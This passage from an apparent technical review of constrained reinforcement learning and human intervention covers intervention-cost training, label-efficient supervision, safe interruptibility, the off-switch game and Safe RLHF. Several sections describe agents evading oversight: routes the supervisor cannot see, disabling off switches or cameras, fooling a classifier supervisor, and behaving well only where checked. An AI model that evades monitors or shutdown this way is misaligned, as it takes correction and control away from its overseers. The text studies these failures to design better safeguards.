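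These programs caused far fewer catastrophes than programs without supervision, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games. Saunders and colleagues blame catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it has learned when it trains on new data. Once the program avoids an action, its new experience no longer includes the penalty for that action. Later updates can then make the action likely again, and the program has to repeat the catastrophe to relearn to avoid it. Even after one program had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

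To test this explanation, the researchers measured how often the HIRL program attempted a catastrophe in Pong. The classifier blocked these attempts, so counting them shows what the program would have done without it.

| Learning | Choice of action | Attempts per episode | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | random, from the policy | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| On | always the most likely | 0.079 | 0.017 |
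| Off | random, from the policy | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Off | always the most likely | 0 | 0 |

In normal training the program attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 episodes. Switching learning off removed three quarters of the attempts, and making the frozen policy deterministic removed the rest. Most attempts therefore seem to come from continued learning, and a smaller share from the policy's randomness. The evidence is moderate, since the drop from 0.012 to 0.003 attempts per episode is only about 2.2 times its standard error.

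The rise to 0.079 is harder to explain. The deterministic policy made more than six times as many attempts as the stochastic one, but it should have made fewer if the attempts were unlucky random choices. Forgetting could account for this. A stochastic policy occasionally tries an action whose penalty it has partly forgotten, and each new penalty makes the action less likely again. A deterministic policy doesn't try the action until it has become the most likely one, and then tries it every time until training corrects it.

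Another possible explanation is that always taking the most likely action made the learning worse. The program learned Pong with A3C, a policy gradient method, and such methods assume that actions are drawn at random from the policy. Switching learning off doesn't show that forgetting is the cause either, because it stops all changes to the network, not just forgetting. A more direct test would keep old blocked actions in the training data. If forgetting is the cause, attempts at them should nearly disappear.

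CPO also learns only from fresh episodes, so it may have the same problem, although these experiments did not include it. A cost limit would not necessarily help. A limit of 0.1 attempts per episode allows eight times as many as the Pong program made, and at the program's rate of 0.012, more than half of all 50-episode batches would contain no attempts. An operator can either stop training before removing the supervisor or keep the supervisor permanently, as HIRL does by leaving the classifier in place. An operator who stops training needs to test the policy before freezing it, because if its probability of disaster swings as widely as it did in Pong, that probability could be high when training stops.

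### The cost of human labels

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a classifier with a simple formula:

$$C = t \times \rho \times N.$$

Here $t$ is the time a person takes to label one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and $N$ is the number of attempted catastrophes needed to train the classifier. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

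The labour was this low only because the untrained program attempted the catastrophe so often. Once the program had learned to avoid it, after about 200,000 frames, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. If the person had started labelling then, the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break. Even at 0.1 seconds per frame, which Saunders and colleagues consider the limit for a person, the labelling would have taken two weeks.

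A policy that avoids interventions therefore gives the classifier fewer examples to learn from. If the classifier needs 120 stops, the delivery robot produces them in 300 runs when it always takes the short route, 1,200 runs at a limit of 0.1 stops per run, and 6,000 runs on the long route. The examples may also be unrepresentative, because those from early in training show the mistakes of a clumsy policy, while the classifier will later have to judge a skilled one.

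Saunders and colleagues ran into this problem in Space Invaders. When the person blocked the program from shooting the left-hand barrier, it learned to stay to the left of that barrier, where it avoided penalties. For many episodes it never went near the other two barriers, and they estimate that collecting enough examples there would have taken 70 hours. They solved the problem by starting some episodes in the middle or on the right of the screen.

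That worked because they knew where the danger was and could put the program there. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, a program might need 100 million frames just to find all the ledges it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would have to watch for at least a year. They suggest using programs that seek out danger early in training and bringing the person back as the program's behaviour changes.

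A good starting policy sharpens the trade-off. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, first trained a simulated quadrotor to land by imitating a person, then let the person correct it during flight. This took 32% less data on average than demonstrations alone. Such initial training helps the policy, but by the formula above, a classifier of dangerous actions would take more effort to train because the policy would make fewer dangerous mistakes.

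### Asking for fewer labels

If a failure is permanent until someone helps, a person doesn't have to label every state. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents PAINT, a method that labels states by binary search, which works because every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible. In a run of 1,000 states, a person first labels the middle one. If the robot could still recover there, the person next labels the middle of the second half, and otherwise the middle of the first half. Repeating this finds where the run went wrong in about ten labels. In a simulated maze, 3,260 answers from a person were enough to label all 200,000 states.

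PAINT trains a classifier on these labels and requests help when the classifier gives the current state less than a 50% chance of being reversible. It also assigns irreversible states a lower reward than any the task can give. On two simulated tasks in which a robot moves objects on a table, it requested help about once every 25,000 steps. After a request, the agent can act at random for a while before the person resets it. These random actions supply more examples of irreversible states, and in the maze PAINT learned less efficiently without them.

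PAINT would not suit every intervention. Its search assumes that a good state never follows a bad one, which is false for a car that drifts out of its lane and back again. The person also answers only after the failure, which is acceptable for an object on the floor but not for the catastrophes HIRL is meant to prevent. The classifier may not recognise a danger that first appears late in training, which delays the call for help.

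Another way to save labels is to reuse old corrections as the policy changes. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) trains a function to predict when the supervisor would intervene. In each state where the supervisor has acted, the target is −1 for the supervisor's action and +1 for the policy's current action if the two differ enough. Once the policy learns to act like the supervisor in that state, the +1 target disappears without a new label. The method, AIM, also passes these values back to earlier states so that it can trigger a request for help before the policy makes a mistake.

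In simulated driving, AIM involved the supervisor in 1,900 of 7,700 training steps and reached a test success rate of 82%. Thrifty-DAgger, which brings in the supervisor in unfamiliar or risky states, reached 58% with 2,000 supervised steps out of 9,500. Without the step that passes values backwards, AIM's success rate fell to 57%. The supervisor was a trained network that succeeded 84% of the time, and Cai and colleagues assumed its actions were correct. These results therefore don't show how well AIM would work with people who make mistakes or react late.

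### Learned supervisors on real robots

Another reason to automate supervision is that each real robot would otherwise need its own operator. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several robots work at once and join a queue when they need help. A detector compares each run with successful demonstrations and raises an alarm when the difference becomes too large. The system sets this threshold from successful runs and adjusts it after missed failures and false alarms.

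On four tasks, including folding a towel and hanging up a mug, the detector was nearly 95% accurate, with failed and successful runs weighted equally. That is useful for calling an operator when a robot has dropped something, but HIRL needs far greater reliability for catastrophes. The robots learned by imitation, without a reward or an intervention cost.

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to CPO's problem. It uses a CMDP with a cost of 1 for failures that need human intervention, such as breaking a fragile object. Before reinforcement learning begins, it trains a model on demonstrations of success and failure, so the model can learn to predict failures without the policy having to make mistakes first. During reinforcement learning, the model predicts the cost of the next few steps, and if that cost is too high, a separate recovery policy takes over. On a real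 robot arm, this reduced failures needing intervention by 73.1% on average.

The predictor and the recovery policy stay fixed throughout training, so they don't drift, but they also can't learn about new kinds of failure. The policy trains on the recovery action as if it had chosen that action, and it isn't penalized for the proposal that the recovery policy replaced. The cost limit therefore works mainly as a filter on actions, and it isn't clear how safe the policy would be without the filter.

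Many interventions are prompted by a lack of progress rather than by danger. A classifier trained on the decisions of the people in *Q-OIL*'s study, for example, would mostly learn to detect when progress has stalled. *UniIntervene* (2026) uses stalled progress as its trigger. It estimates how close the robot is to finishing and adds up how far the robot's recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate. A brief setback, such as letting go of an object to grip it again, does not trigger an intervention. If the robot stays stuck, a recovery policy steers it towards a promising state from an earlier run.

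Its stated objective subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for every step with a human intervention. On five tasks with a real robot arm, the method needed human control for 14.6% of steps, compared with 34.3% for HIL-SERL, in which an operator corrects the robot throughout training. It succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 81% for HIL-SERL, but with only 100 test episodes for each method, that difference could easily be chance. Failure-Aware RL, added to HIL-SERL in the same tests, needed human control for 24.6% of steps and succeeded 77% of the time.

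A learned supervisor's performance can depend on more than the accuracy of its classifier. When the experimenters removed UniIntervene's memory of earlier runs, it detected the need for an intervention exactly as well on recorded data. But success on two tasks fell from 95% to 85%, and human control rose from 11.1% to 16.1% of steps, because the recovery policy had worse targets. People are also still needed for rare, dangerous or unfamiliar failures, for which a learned supervisor has the fewest examples.

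UniIntervene trains its supervisor in advance, so the supervisor may keep intervening in situations that the policy has since learned to handle. Its successor, *UniIntervene++*, keeps training the supervisor alongside the policy. If the supervisor always helped, the training data would not show whether the policy had improved, so UniIntervene++ regularly has the policy act without help. These periods get longer after repeated successes and shorter after the robot strays too far or a person has to step in for safety. As the policy's success rate at moving a ring rose from 0 to 88%, its share of control during training rose from 36% to 91%.

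The table gives averages for five tasks on a real robot arm, three of which are nearly the same as tasks in the earlier tests. AutoSERL, another automated method, guides the robot back towards a single recorded demonstration.

| Method | Steps under human control | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 54.0% | 83.7% |
| UniIntervene | 18.8% | 83.7% |
| AutoSERL | 14.3% | 73.7% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.8% | 89.7% |

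UniIntervene++ almost eliminated human control, but the policy still had help on 56% of training steps, nearly all of it automated. Much of that help came from a task-specific program that plans movements and grasps from the estimated positions of objects. With neither this program nor a person to help, the policy never succeeded on either task the experimenters tried. Some of the operator's work has therefore moved from supervising the robot to preparing the program.

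An operator who wants to limit interventions would have to decide whether to count only human-controlled steps or all assisted steps. This training run would meet a 1% limit on human-controlled steps but far exceed the same limit on all assisted steps. The number of human-controlled steps measures human labour, but the operator also has to count automated interventions to measure how much the policy still depends on help. UniIntervene++ does penalize automated help, but it applies the penalty to the supervisor that gives the help rather than to the policy that needs it.

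## When fewer interventions do not mean safer behaviour

Even a complete count of interventions, human and automated, leaves out harm that no supervisor reacts to. Suppose that on the short and long routes the delivery robot's supervisor stops it exactly when it does something harmful. A third route then opens behind a row of warehouses. It earns 9 on average, and the robot does something harmful on 40% of runs there, as often as on the short route. But the supervisor can rarely see behind the warehouses and stops only 5% of those runs. (A run counts as harmful if the robot does something that the supervisor would stop on seeing it, even if a stop then prevents the damage.)

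| Available routes | Limit on stops | Best policy | Return | Stops per run | Harmful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, long | 0.1 | 21% short, 79% long | 6.84 | 0.1 | 10% |
| All three | 0.1 | 14% short, 86% third | 9.14 | 0.1 | 40% |
| All three | 0.05 | 100% third | 9.00 | 0.05 | 40% |
| All three | 0.026 | 21% third, 79% long | 6.63 | 0.026 | 10% |

With the third route available, the robot earns more and causes the same number of stops, but does four times as much harm. Its Lagrange multiplier falls from 10.53 to 2.86, so the limit seems easier to meet. Halving the limit to 0.05 halves the stops but doesn't change the harm. Bringing the harm back to 10% would require a limit of 0.026, and an operator can't calculate that limit without knowing how much harm the supervisor misses.

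Missed harm would be easier to deal with if the supervisor missed the same share on every route. If that share were half, a limit of 0.05 would hold harm at 10%. Here the supervisor misses none of the harm on the short route and seven eighths of it on the third, and training pushes the policy towards routes where more harm is missed.

The bound on accidents without supervision still holds, but it is less reassuring because the limit applies only to interventions. The new policy triggers an intervention on 10% of runs and does harm that the supervisor misses on another 30%. A separate limit on accidents under supervision, as in CISR, would require a way to count the accidents that the supervisor misses.

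### Why a cost on interventions can reward evasion

The third route was already available to the policy, but the same reasoning applies to a robot that blocks a camera or disables its stop button. The objection to penalising interventions is that it rewards the policy for preventing them. This objection assumes that the policy can make interventions less likely without behaving any better, that training reaches such behaviour, and that this behaviour scores higher on the training objective than what the operator intended. If all three assumptions hold, training will move the policy towards evading intervention.

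A policy has no such influence if the supervisor is equally likely to catch the same harm wherever and however it happens. A program that reads a simulator's true state comes close, but a person with one viewpoint doesn't. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, distinguish two kinds of evasion. An agent can move to situations where the supervisor constrains it less, for example by hiding or by disabling an off switch in advance. It can also stay where it is and choose actions that don't trigger the supervisor. They cite a case from the Atari experiments of Saunders and colleagues, where a program learned to produce inputs that fooled the classifier supervising it.

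Training may also never find the evasive behaviour, because CPO learns about a route only from runs that use it. If the current policy takes the third route once in 1,000 runs, a batch of 200 runs contains no example 82% of the time. For a batch of 3,300, the size CPO needed to limit a rare cost in Point-Gather, that falls to 4%. Larger batches therefore make loopholes easier to find as well as measuring rare costs better. Evasion that takes several steps is much harder to discover by chance. If covering a camera takes ten moves in a row, each with a 10% probability and no benefit until the last, the robot would succeed about once in ten billion attempts.

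Finally, evasion has to be worth its price. It pays when

$$\text{reward given up} < \lambda \times \text{interventions avoided}.$$

At the original multiplier of 10.53, moving a run from the short route to the third gives up 1 unit of reward and avoids 0.35 stops, which would carry a penalty of about 3.7. As the robot uses the third route more, the multiplier falls to 2.86, where the penalty avoided equals the 1 unit of reward given up. The third route earns 9, but with a stop rate of 5%, it would be part of the best policy at any reward above 6.32.

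A limit with slack does not create this pressure, because its multiplier is zero. Under a limit of 0.5 stops per run, the robot would always take the short route. That route would still be harmful on 40% of runs, but the supervisor would see and stop each harmful run. A binding limit rewards each avoided intervention by an amount equal to the limit's multiplier, while a fixed penalty keeps rewarding it by the same amount however rare interventions become.

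The pressure is greatest during CPO's recovery steps, which ignore reward. Suppose the robot starts by choosing each route a third of the time. With a trust region of 0.01, one update can't bring it back to 0.1 stops, so CPO takes a recovery step. This cuts the short route to 27% of runs and raises the other two almost equally, the third route to 36% and the long route to 37%, because their stop rates are almost the same. Stops fall by 15%, but harm falls by only 5%.

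Slack removes only the pressure that comes from the cost, and the policy may still avoid stops to keep the reward they would forfeit.

### Learning that ignores interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives an example in which lost reward alone changes a robot's behaviour. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The interrupted trips earn nothing, so the robot has more reason to stay in and sort.

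Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn as if the shutdowns would never happen again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change to the policy instead of an event in the environment. The robot acts according to

$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a|s) + \big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a|s),$$

where $\pi$ is its own policy, $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ the policy it must follow during an interruption, and $I(s)$ the probability that the situation calls for one. The factor $\theta_t$ starts below 1, because constant interruptions could keep the robot from exploring, and rises towards 1 over time. Learning is safely interruptible if $\pi$ still ends up making the choices that would be best without interruptions.

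Whether an algorithm has this property depends on how it values the next step. Q-learning and Sarsa, two classic algorithms, both keep a table of action-values and move each entry towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma\max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}}).$$

Q-learning computes its estimates as if the best action comes next, whatever the supervisor does. Sarsa uses the action the agent executes next, so interruptions lower its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong prove that, in finite problems where the agent can always reach every state and keeps trying every action, Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not.

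Their counterexample for Sarsa has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. Moving back and forth between the states earns 1 per step, for a total of 2, while staying in the first earns 0.9 per step, for a total of 1.8. Interruptions happen only in the second state, where they force the agent to take an action that earns nothing. If they happen at least half the time, moving is worth no more than 1.75, and Sarsa learns to stay in the first state. Sarsa can avoid this if, when the supervisor overrides the agent, it updates its table with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the supervisor imposed.

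Safe interruptibility and an intervention cost have opposite aims. A safely interruptible delivery robot would always take the short route if the stops were its only drawback, and the supervisor would keep stopping it on 40% of runs. That makes sense under Orseau and Armstrong's assumption that the reward function is already correct, since the robot then has nothing to learn from an interruption. Operators penalise interventions when the reward leaves out some of the harm. Once they subtract that penalty from the reward, a Q-learning agent learns to avoid interventions as it would any other loss. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, such as CPO, can easily be made safely interruptible.

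### How algorithms respond to overridden actions

Langlois and Everitt study a more general problem, in which the executed action can depend on the agent's whole policy, not only on the action it currently proposes. In one of their tests, an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the option it did not choose. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either case. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor tries out its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3.

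The average rewards below follow from these rules. Virtual Sarsa is the version with the fix. The evolution strategy tries variations of the whole policy and keeps the ones that score well.

| Algorithm | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
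| Evolution strategy | reality | completes | exploits | 2.7 |

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. An agent that chose reality and always completed the task properly would average 1.8. The evolution strategy scored higher by behaving well only where the supervisor checked. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did worst because the supervisor kept catching them. Langlois and Everitt nevertheless argue that these two agents are preferable because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

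An algorithm that ignores a supervisor's changes to its actions has the drawback of also ignoring damage to itself, as two further tests showed. In one, a supervisor could prevent the agent from moving unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its actions then became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky.

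The operator can influence this by choosing which action to record. Langlois and Everitt note that if Q-learning is trained on the proposed action instead of the executed one, the change from one to the other becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning takes it into account. A penalty for interventions has to apply to the proposed action, so applying it correctly means that Q-learning no longer ignores interventions.

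None of these tests put a cost on interventions or included CPO. In supervised operation, CPO estimates how each proposal affects later reward and cost, so it should respond to a supervisor who changes either. It would probably not learn to behave well in simulation as the evolution strategy did, because a policy gradient credits an action only with what happens later in the same episode, and in this task good behaviour in simulation increases reward in other episodes.

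### A robot with a reason to accept a stop

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, look for a robot that does better by leaving its off switch alone. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow or stop it. The action is worth $U$ to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's goal is to maximise $U$, but it doesn't know what $U$ is. Compared with its best alternative, waiting gains

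$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_H(U)\,U\big] - \max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\big),$$

where $\pi_H(U)$ is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead.

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to its plan being worth 10 and 0.4 to its being worth −5. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. A person with perfect judgement would stop only the bad plans, making them worth 0, so waiting for the person's decision is worth 6. If the person decides wrongly with probability $e$, waiting is worth $6 - 8e$, which is better than acting at once when $e$ is below 25%. If the person presses the switch at random, regardless of the plan's value, waiting is never better than acting at once.

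Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational person waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative. If the robot is certain of $U$, any chance of a mistaken decision is a reason not to wait. When the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain is

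$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_H'(U)\big] - |\mu|\,P(\text{the person overrules the robot's best guess}).$$

Here $\pi_H'$ measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises. The robot has the strongest reason to wait when it is very uncertain and the person's decisions depend strongly on $U$. But a designer can't simply exaggerate the uncertainty, because the robot would then choose worse actions.

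Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models people's limited rationality in several ways and again finds that a robot leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

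In the off-switch game, a stop gives the robot information about the plan. Penalizing the robot for each stop can reverse its preference for waiting. In the example, 40% of plans are bad, so with a penalty of $\lambda$ per stop, waiting for the person with perfect judgement is worth $6 - 0.4\lambda$. Acting at once is still worth 4, so any penalty above 5 gives the robot a reason to bypass a supervisor who never makes a mistake.

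A CMDP also treats the supervisor as part of the environment, and CPO has no beliefs about what the supervisor wants. *The Oversight Game* (2025) includes the off-switch game as a special case but is closer to reinforcement learning, because the agent's reason to defer comes from learned rewards instead of uncertainty. The designer therefore has to find rewards that make asking worthwhile. The off-switch game also covers only one decision, and the person's response is the robot's only source of information about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

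### Charging for harm instead of stops

An operator can base the cost on harm instead of on stops. A reviewer judges each run afterwards and assigns a cost for any harm, whether or not the supervisor intervened. The third route then has the same cost as the short one but earns less reward, so the robot goes back to taking the short route on 21% of runs and the long one on the rest. Unnecessary stops also add no cost, which removes one cause of overcautious policies.

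The reviewer should assign a cost to a harmful proposal even if the supervisor blocked it in time. If only completed harm counted, the policy would incur no cost when the supervisor stopped it in time, and it could learn to rely on the supervisor, as HACO's car did when trained without an intervention cost.

This remedy works only if the reviewer can see what the supervisor missed. Reviewing just the runs that the supervisor stopped would find 0.05 harmful runs per run on the third route, the same as before. The operator therefore has to audit some of the other runs as well, chosen at random and with evidence the supervisor didn't have, such as the robot's own sensor logs. If the reviewer audits a fraction $f$ of them and counts each harmful one as $1/f$, the average cost on the third route is

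$$0.05 + f\times 0.35\times\frac{1}{f} = 0.4,$$

which is the true rate of harm. The weighting is important. If each harmful run counted only once, the operator would have to audit about 73% of the unstopped runs before the third route stopped paying.

The estimate of the weighted cost is noisy when the reviewer audits few runs. If the reviewer audits 5% of unstopped runs, each harmful run found in an audit counts as 20. An estimate of the cost from 200 runs on the third route then has a standard error of 0.19, nearly twice the limit of 0.1. Auditing every run would reduce the standard error to about 0.035.

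Detecting a problem takes much less work than training on the audits. Under the policy that takes the third route 86% of the time, one in three unstopped runs is harmful, so ten random audits of those runs would have a 98% chance of finding at least one harmful run. But if only 0.5% of unstopped runs were harmful, the reviewer would need about 600 audits for a 95% chance of finding one.

### Keeping some evidence out of training

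Once audits affect the cost, training can also produce behaviour that evades them. If the auditor relies on the robot's camera, the robot could reduce its cost by pointing the camera elsewhere. The operator can guard against this by keeping a separate source of evidence, such as a fixed camera behind the warehouses, and never using it to calculate the reward or the cost. Training then doesn't directly reward the robot for fooling that camera.

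OpenAI recommends a similar separation for its largest models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines recommend using automated graders, which score the model's work, to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. But the graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because training could then make the reasoning look innocent without changing the behaviour, and so make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. The guidelines also call for tamper-proof records of what the model did.

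This separation can fail by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses training runs for recent OpenAI models in which some graders saw the model's reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. A less obvious failure can occur even when the graders never see the evidence. If the operator keeps retraining the delivery robot until the fixed camera records no harm, the final robot may pass because it happens to avoid the camera.

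Evidence kept out of training can also become less useful as systems change. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The operator therefore needs to keep checking that monitoring works. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes doing this during training and before deployment. For the delivery robot, the operator could stage harmful runs behind the warehouses and count how many the fixed camera catches.

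## Cost limits and interventions for language models and AI agents

Developers of a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can also have people judge how harmful its output is and use those judgements as a cost. The state is the prompt $x$, the action is the response $y$, and $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the model writes that response. A trained network called the reward model scores how helpful the response is, and another called the cost model scores how harmful it is. If each episode is a single response, the model's choices don't affect which prompt comes next, so the shift in visited states that causes the error in CPO's predictions doesn't arise, just as it didn't for the delivery robot with one decision.

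An agent is a language model that uses tools such as web searches or a command line over many steps. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the whole text so far as the state, including the user's request, the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. A different choice early on therefore changes the state at every later step. Each tool call has a price, and the total must stay within a hard budget.

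### Safe RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. If reviewers give only one overall ranking, each has to decide how much harm to accept in exchange for helpfulness. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked reviewers to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Reviewers also labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% for a single overall ranking.

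The cost model learns from both the harm rankings and the safety labels. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful response and $y_l$ the less harmful one, training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $s$ is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The first term puts the two responses in order, and the other two place the boundary between safe and unsafe at zero. A score of 2 then means that the model gives the response an 88% probability of being harmful.

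Dai and colleagues wanted every response to score below zero, but that is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(y,x)] \le d.$$

(They write $d$ with the opposite sign.) This guarantees less than a limit on interventions, because these costs can be negative. If 90% of responses score −3 and 10% score +10, the average is −1.7, so the model would meet a limit of −1 even though 10% of its responses were clearly harmful. If the cost were instead 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, a limit of 0.02 would allow at most 2% of responses to count as harmful.

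Training alternates between updating the language model with PPO and updating the Lagrange multiplier according to the average cost. Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B and ran three rounds of label collection and training. The share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges rated the final model more helpful. These results are now historical, since the model was small, with 7 billion parameters, and dates from early 2023. They also don't isolate the effect of the cost limit, because before the second and third rounds the researchers added prompts that had provoked harmful answers.

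Dai and colleagues compared the learned multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 to judge the responses. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than the learned multiplier did. A better fixed weight may exist, since they tried nothing between 2 and 5, but finding it would take more training runs.

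### Why multipliers remain the usual choice

Most later work keeps this basic problem. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the objective of Dai and colleagues and the reward and cost models they released. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives a version with one more term,

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)] - \beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(y,x)]\le d,$$

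where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the language model before reinforcement learning. CPO's trust region moves with the policy, but this term ties the policy to the same starting model throughout training.

The extra term also makes the multiplier better behaved, much as the entropy bonus did for the delivery robot. For a given $\lambda$, the best policy is

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y,x)-\lambda C(y,x)}{\beta}\right),$$

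which changes smoothly as $\lambda$ changes. How to guarantee that the last model in training is a good one is still an open question for language models, according to *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), which proposes a modified update to answer it.

Dai and colleagues compared the learned multiplier with fixed weights, not with CPO, and there seems to be no published comparison with CPO at this scale. Developers probably avoid CPO's own update for practical reasons. It has to approximate both $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$. With ten conjugate gradient iterations for each, it needs 20 multiplications by $H$ before it changes the model, and each takes at least about as much computation as a gradient. For a model with 7 billion parameters, every vector involved takes up 28 gigabytes at four bytes per number. A multiplier adds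 only one number to a PPO program that developers already have. *BeaverTails* (2023) explains that the adjustable weight on the cost is the key difference between ordinary PPO and the version used for Safe RLHF.

Some successors change the constraint or drop the multiplier update. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment*, HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high probability, and SafeDPO trains directly on labelled pairs of responses without reinforcement learning. That paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and makes the trade-off while the model generates text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original approach to models that also take images.

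### Limits for agents and robots

For agents, the cost is often money or computation instead of harm. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) minimises cost while keeping reliability at a level the user chooses, whereas constrained policy optimisation usually maximises reward within a cost limit. Its method combines constrained policy optimisation with conformal prediction, a statistical method for controlling how often a set of candidate answers misses the right one. On questions that require several pieces of evidence, the method cut computing and API costs by up to 30% compared with other cost-aware methods at the same target reliability.

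*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) limits the total cost of each episode instead of the average across episodes. The model earns its reward only if it stays within the limit. The method can shorten a language model's reasoning by counting tokens (words or parts of words) as the cost. A strict limit would leave an untrained model with almost no rewards to learn from, so the method adapts the limit for each prompt during training.

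Vision-language-action models, which control robots using camera images and written instructions, have costs closer to those in Safety Gym. SafeVLA (2025) trains such a model on simulated household tasks. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), SafeVLA maximises task return in a CMDP with a separate budget $d_j$ for each kind of safety cost. Its developers also define what counts as unsafe and create situations that provoke unsafe behaviour, so that training contains enough of it.

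SafeVLA uses PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. *ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that this approach often leaves some violations or makes the robot overcautious, because it trades reward against cost in every state. ShieldVLA instead estimates which states the robot can still stay safe from. It trains the robot to maximise reward within those states and to recover near their edge. Across five benchmarks, its cumulative cost was on average 57% lower than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher. These figures come from the paper that introduced ShieldVLA, but they suggest that a robot can match SafeVLA's success rate at a lower cumulative cost.

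A low cost can also mean that a robot achieved very little. An episode that ends before the robot reaches its goal has less time to accumulate cost. For this reason, *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) reports task completion and episode length alongside cost when it tests SafeVLA's trained models on picking up, finding and fetching objects.

Another objection is that training cannot enforce a limit on each action. *VLSA* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning makes safety a soft objective, and adds a layer that constrains the robot's actions as the robot operates. *SafeDojo* (2026) keeps the CMDP but predicts future safety costs with a model that generates video of what would follow an action. This prediction serves much the same purpose as CPO's danger network, but uses images instead of a few measured distances.

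### Learning when to ask for help

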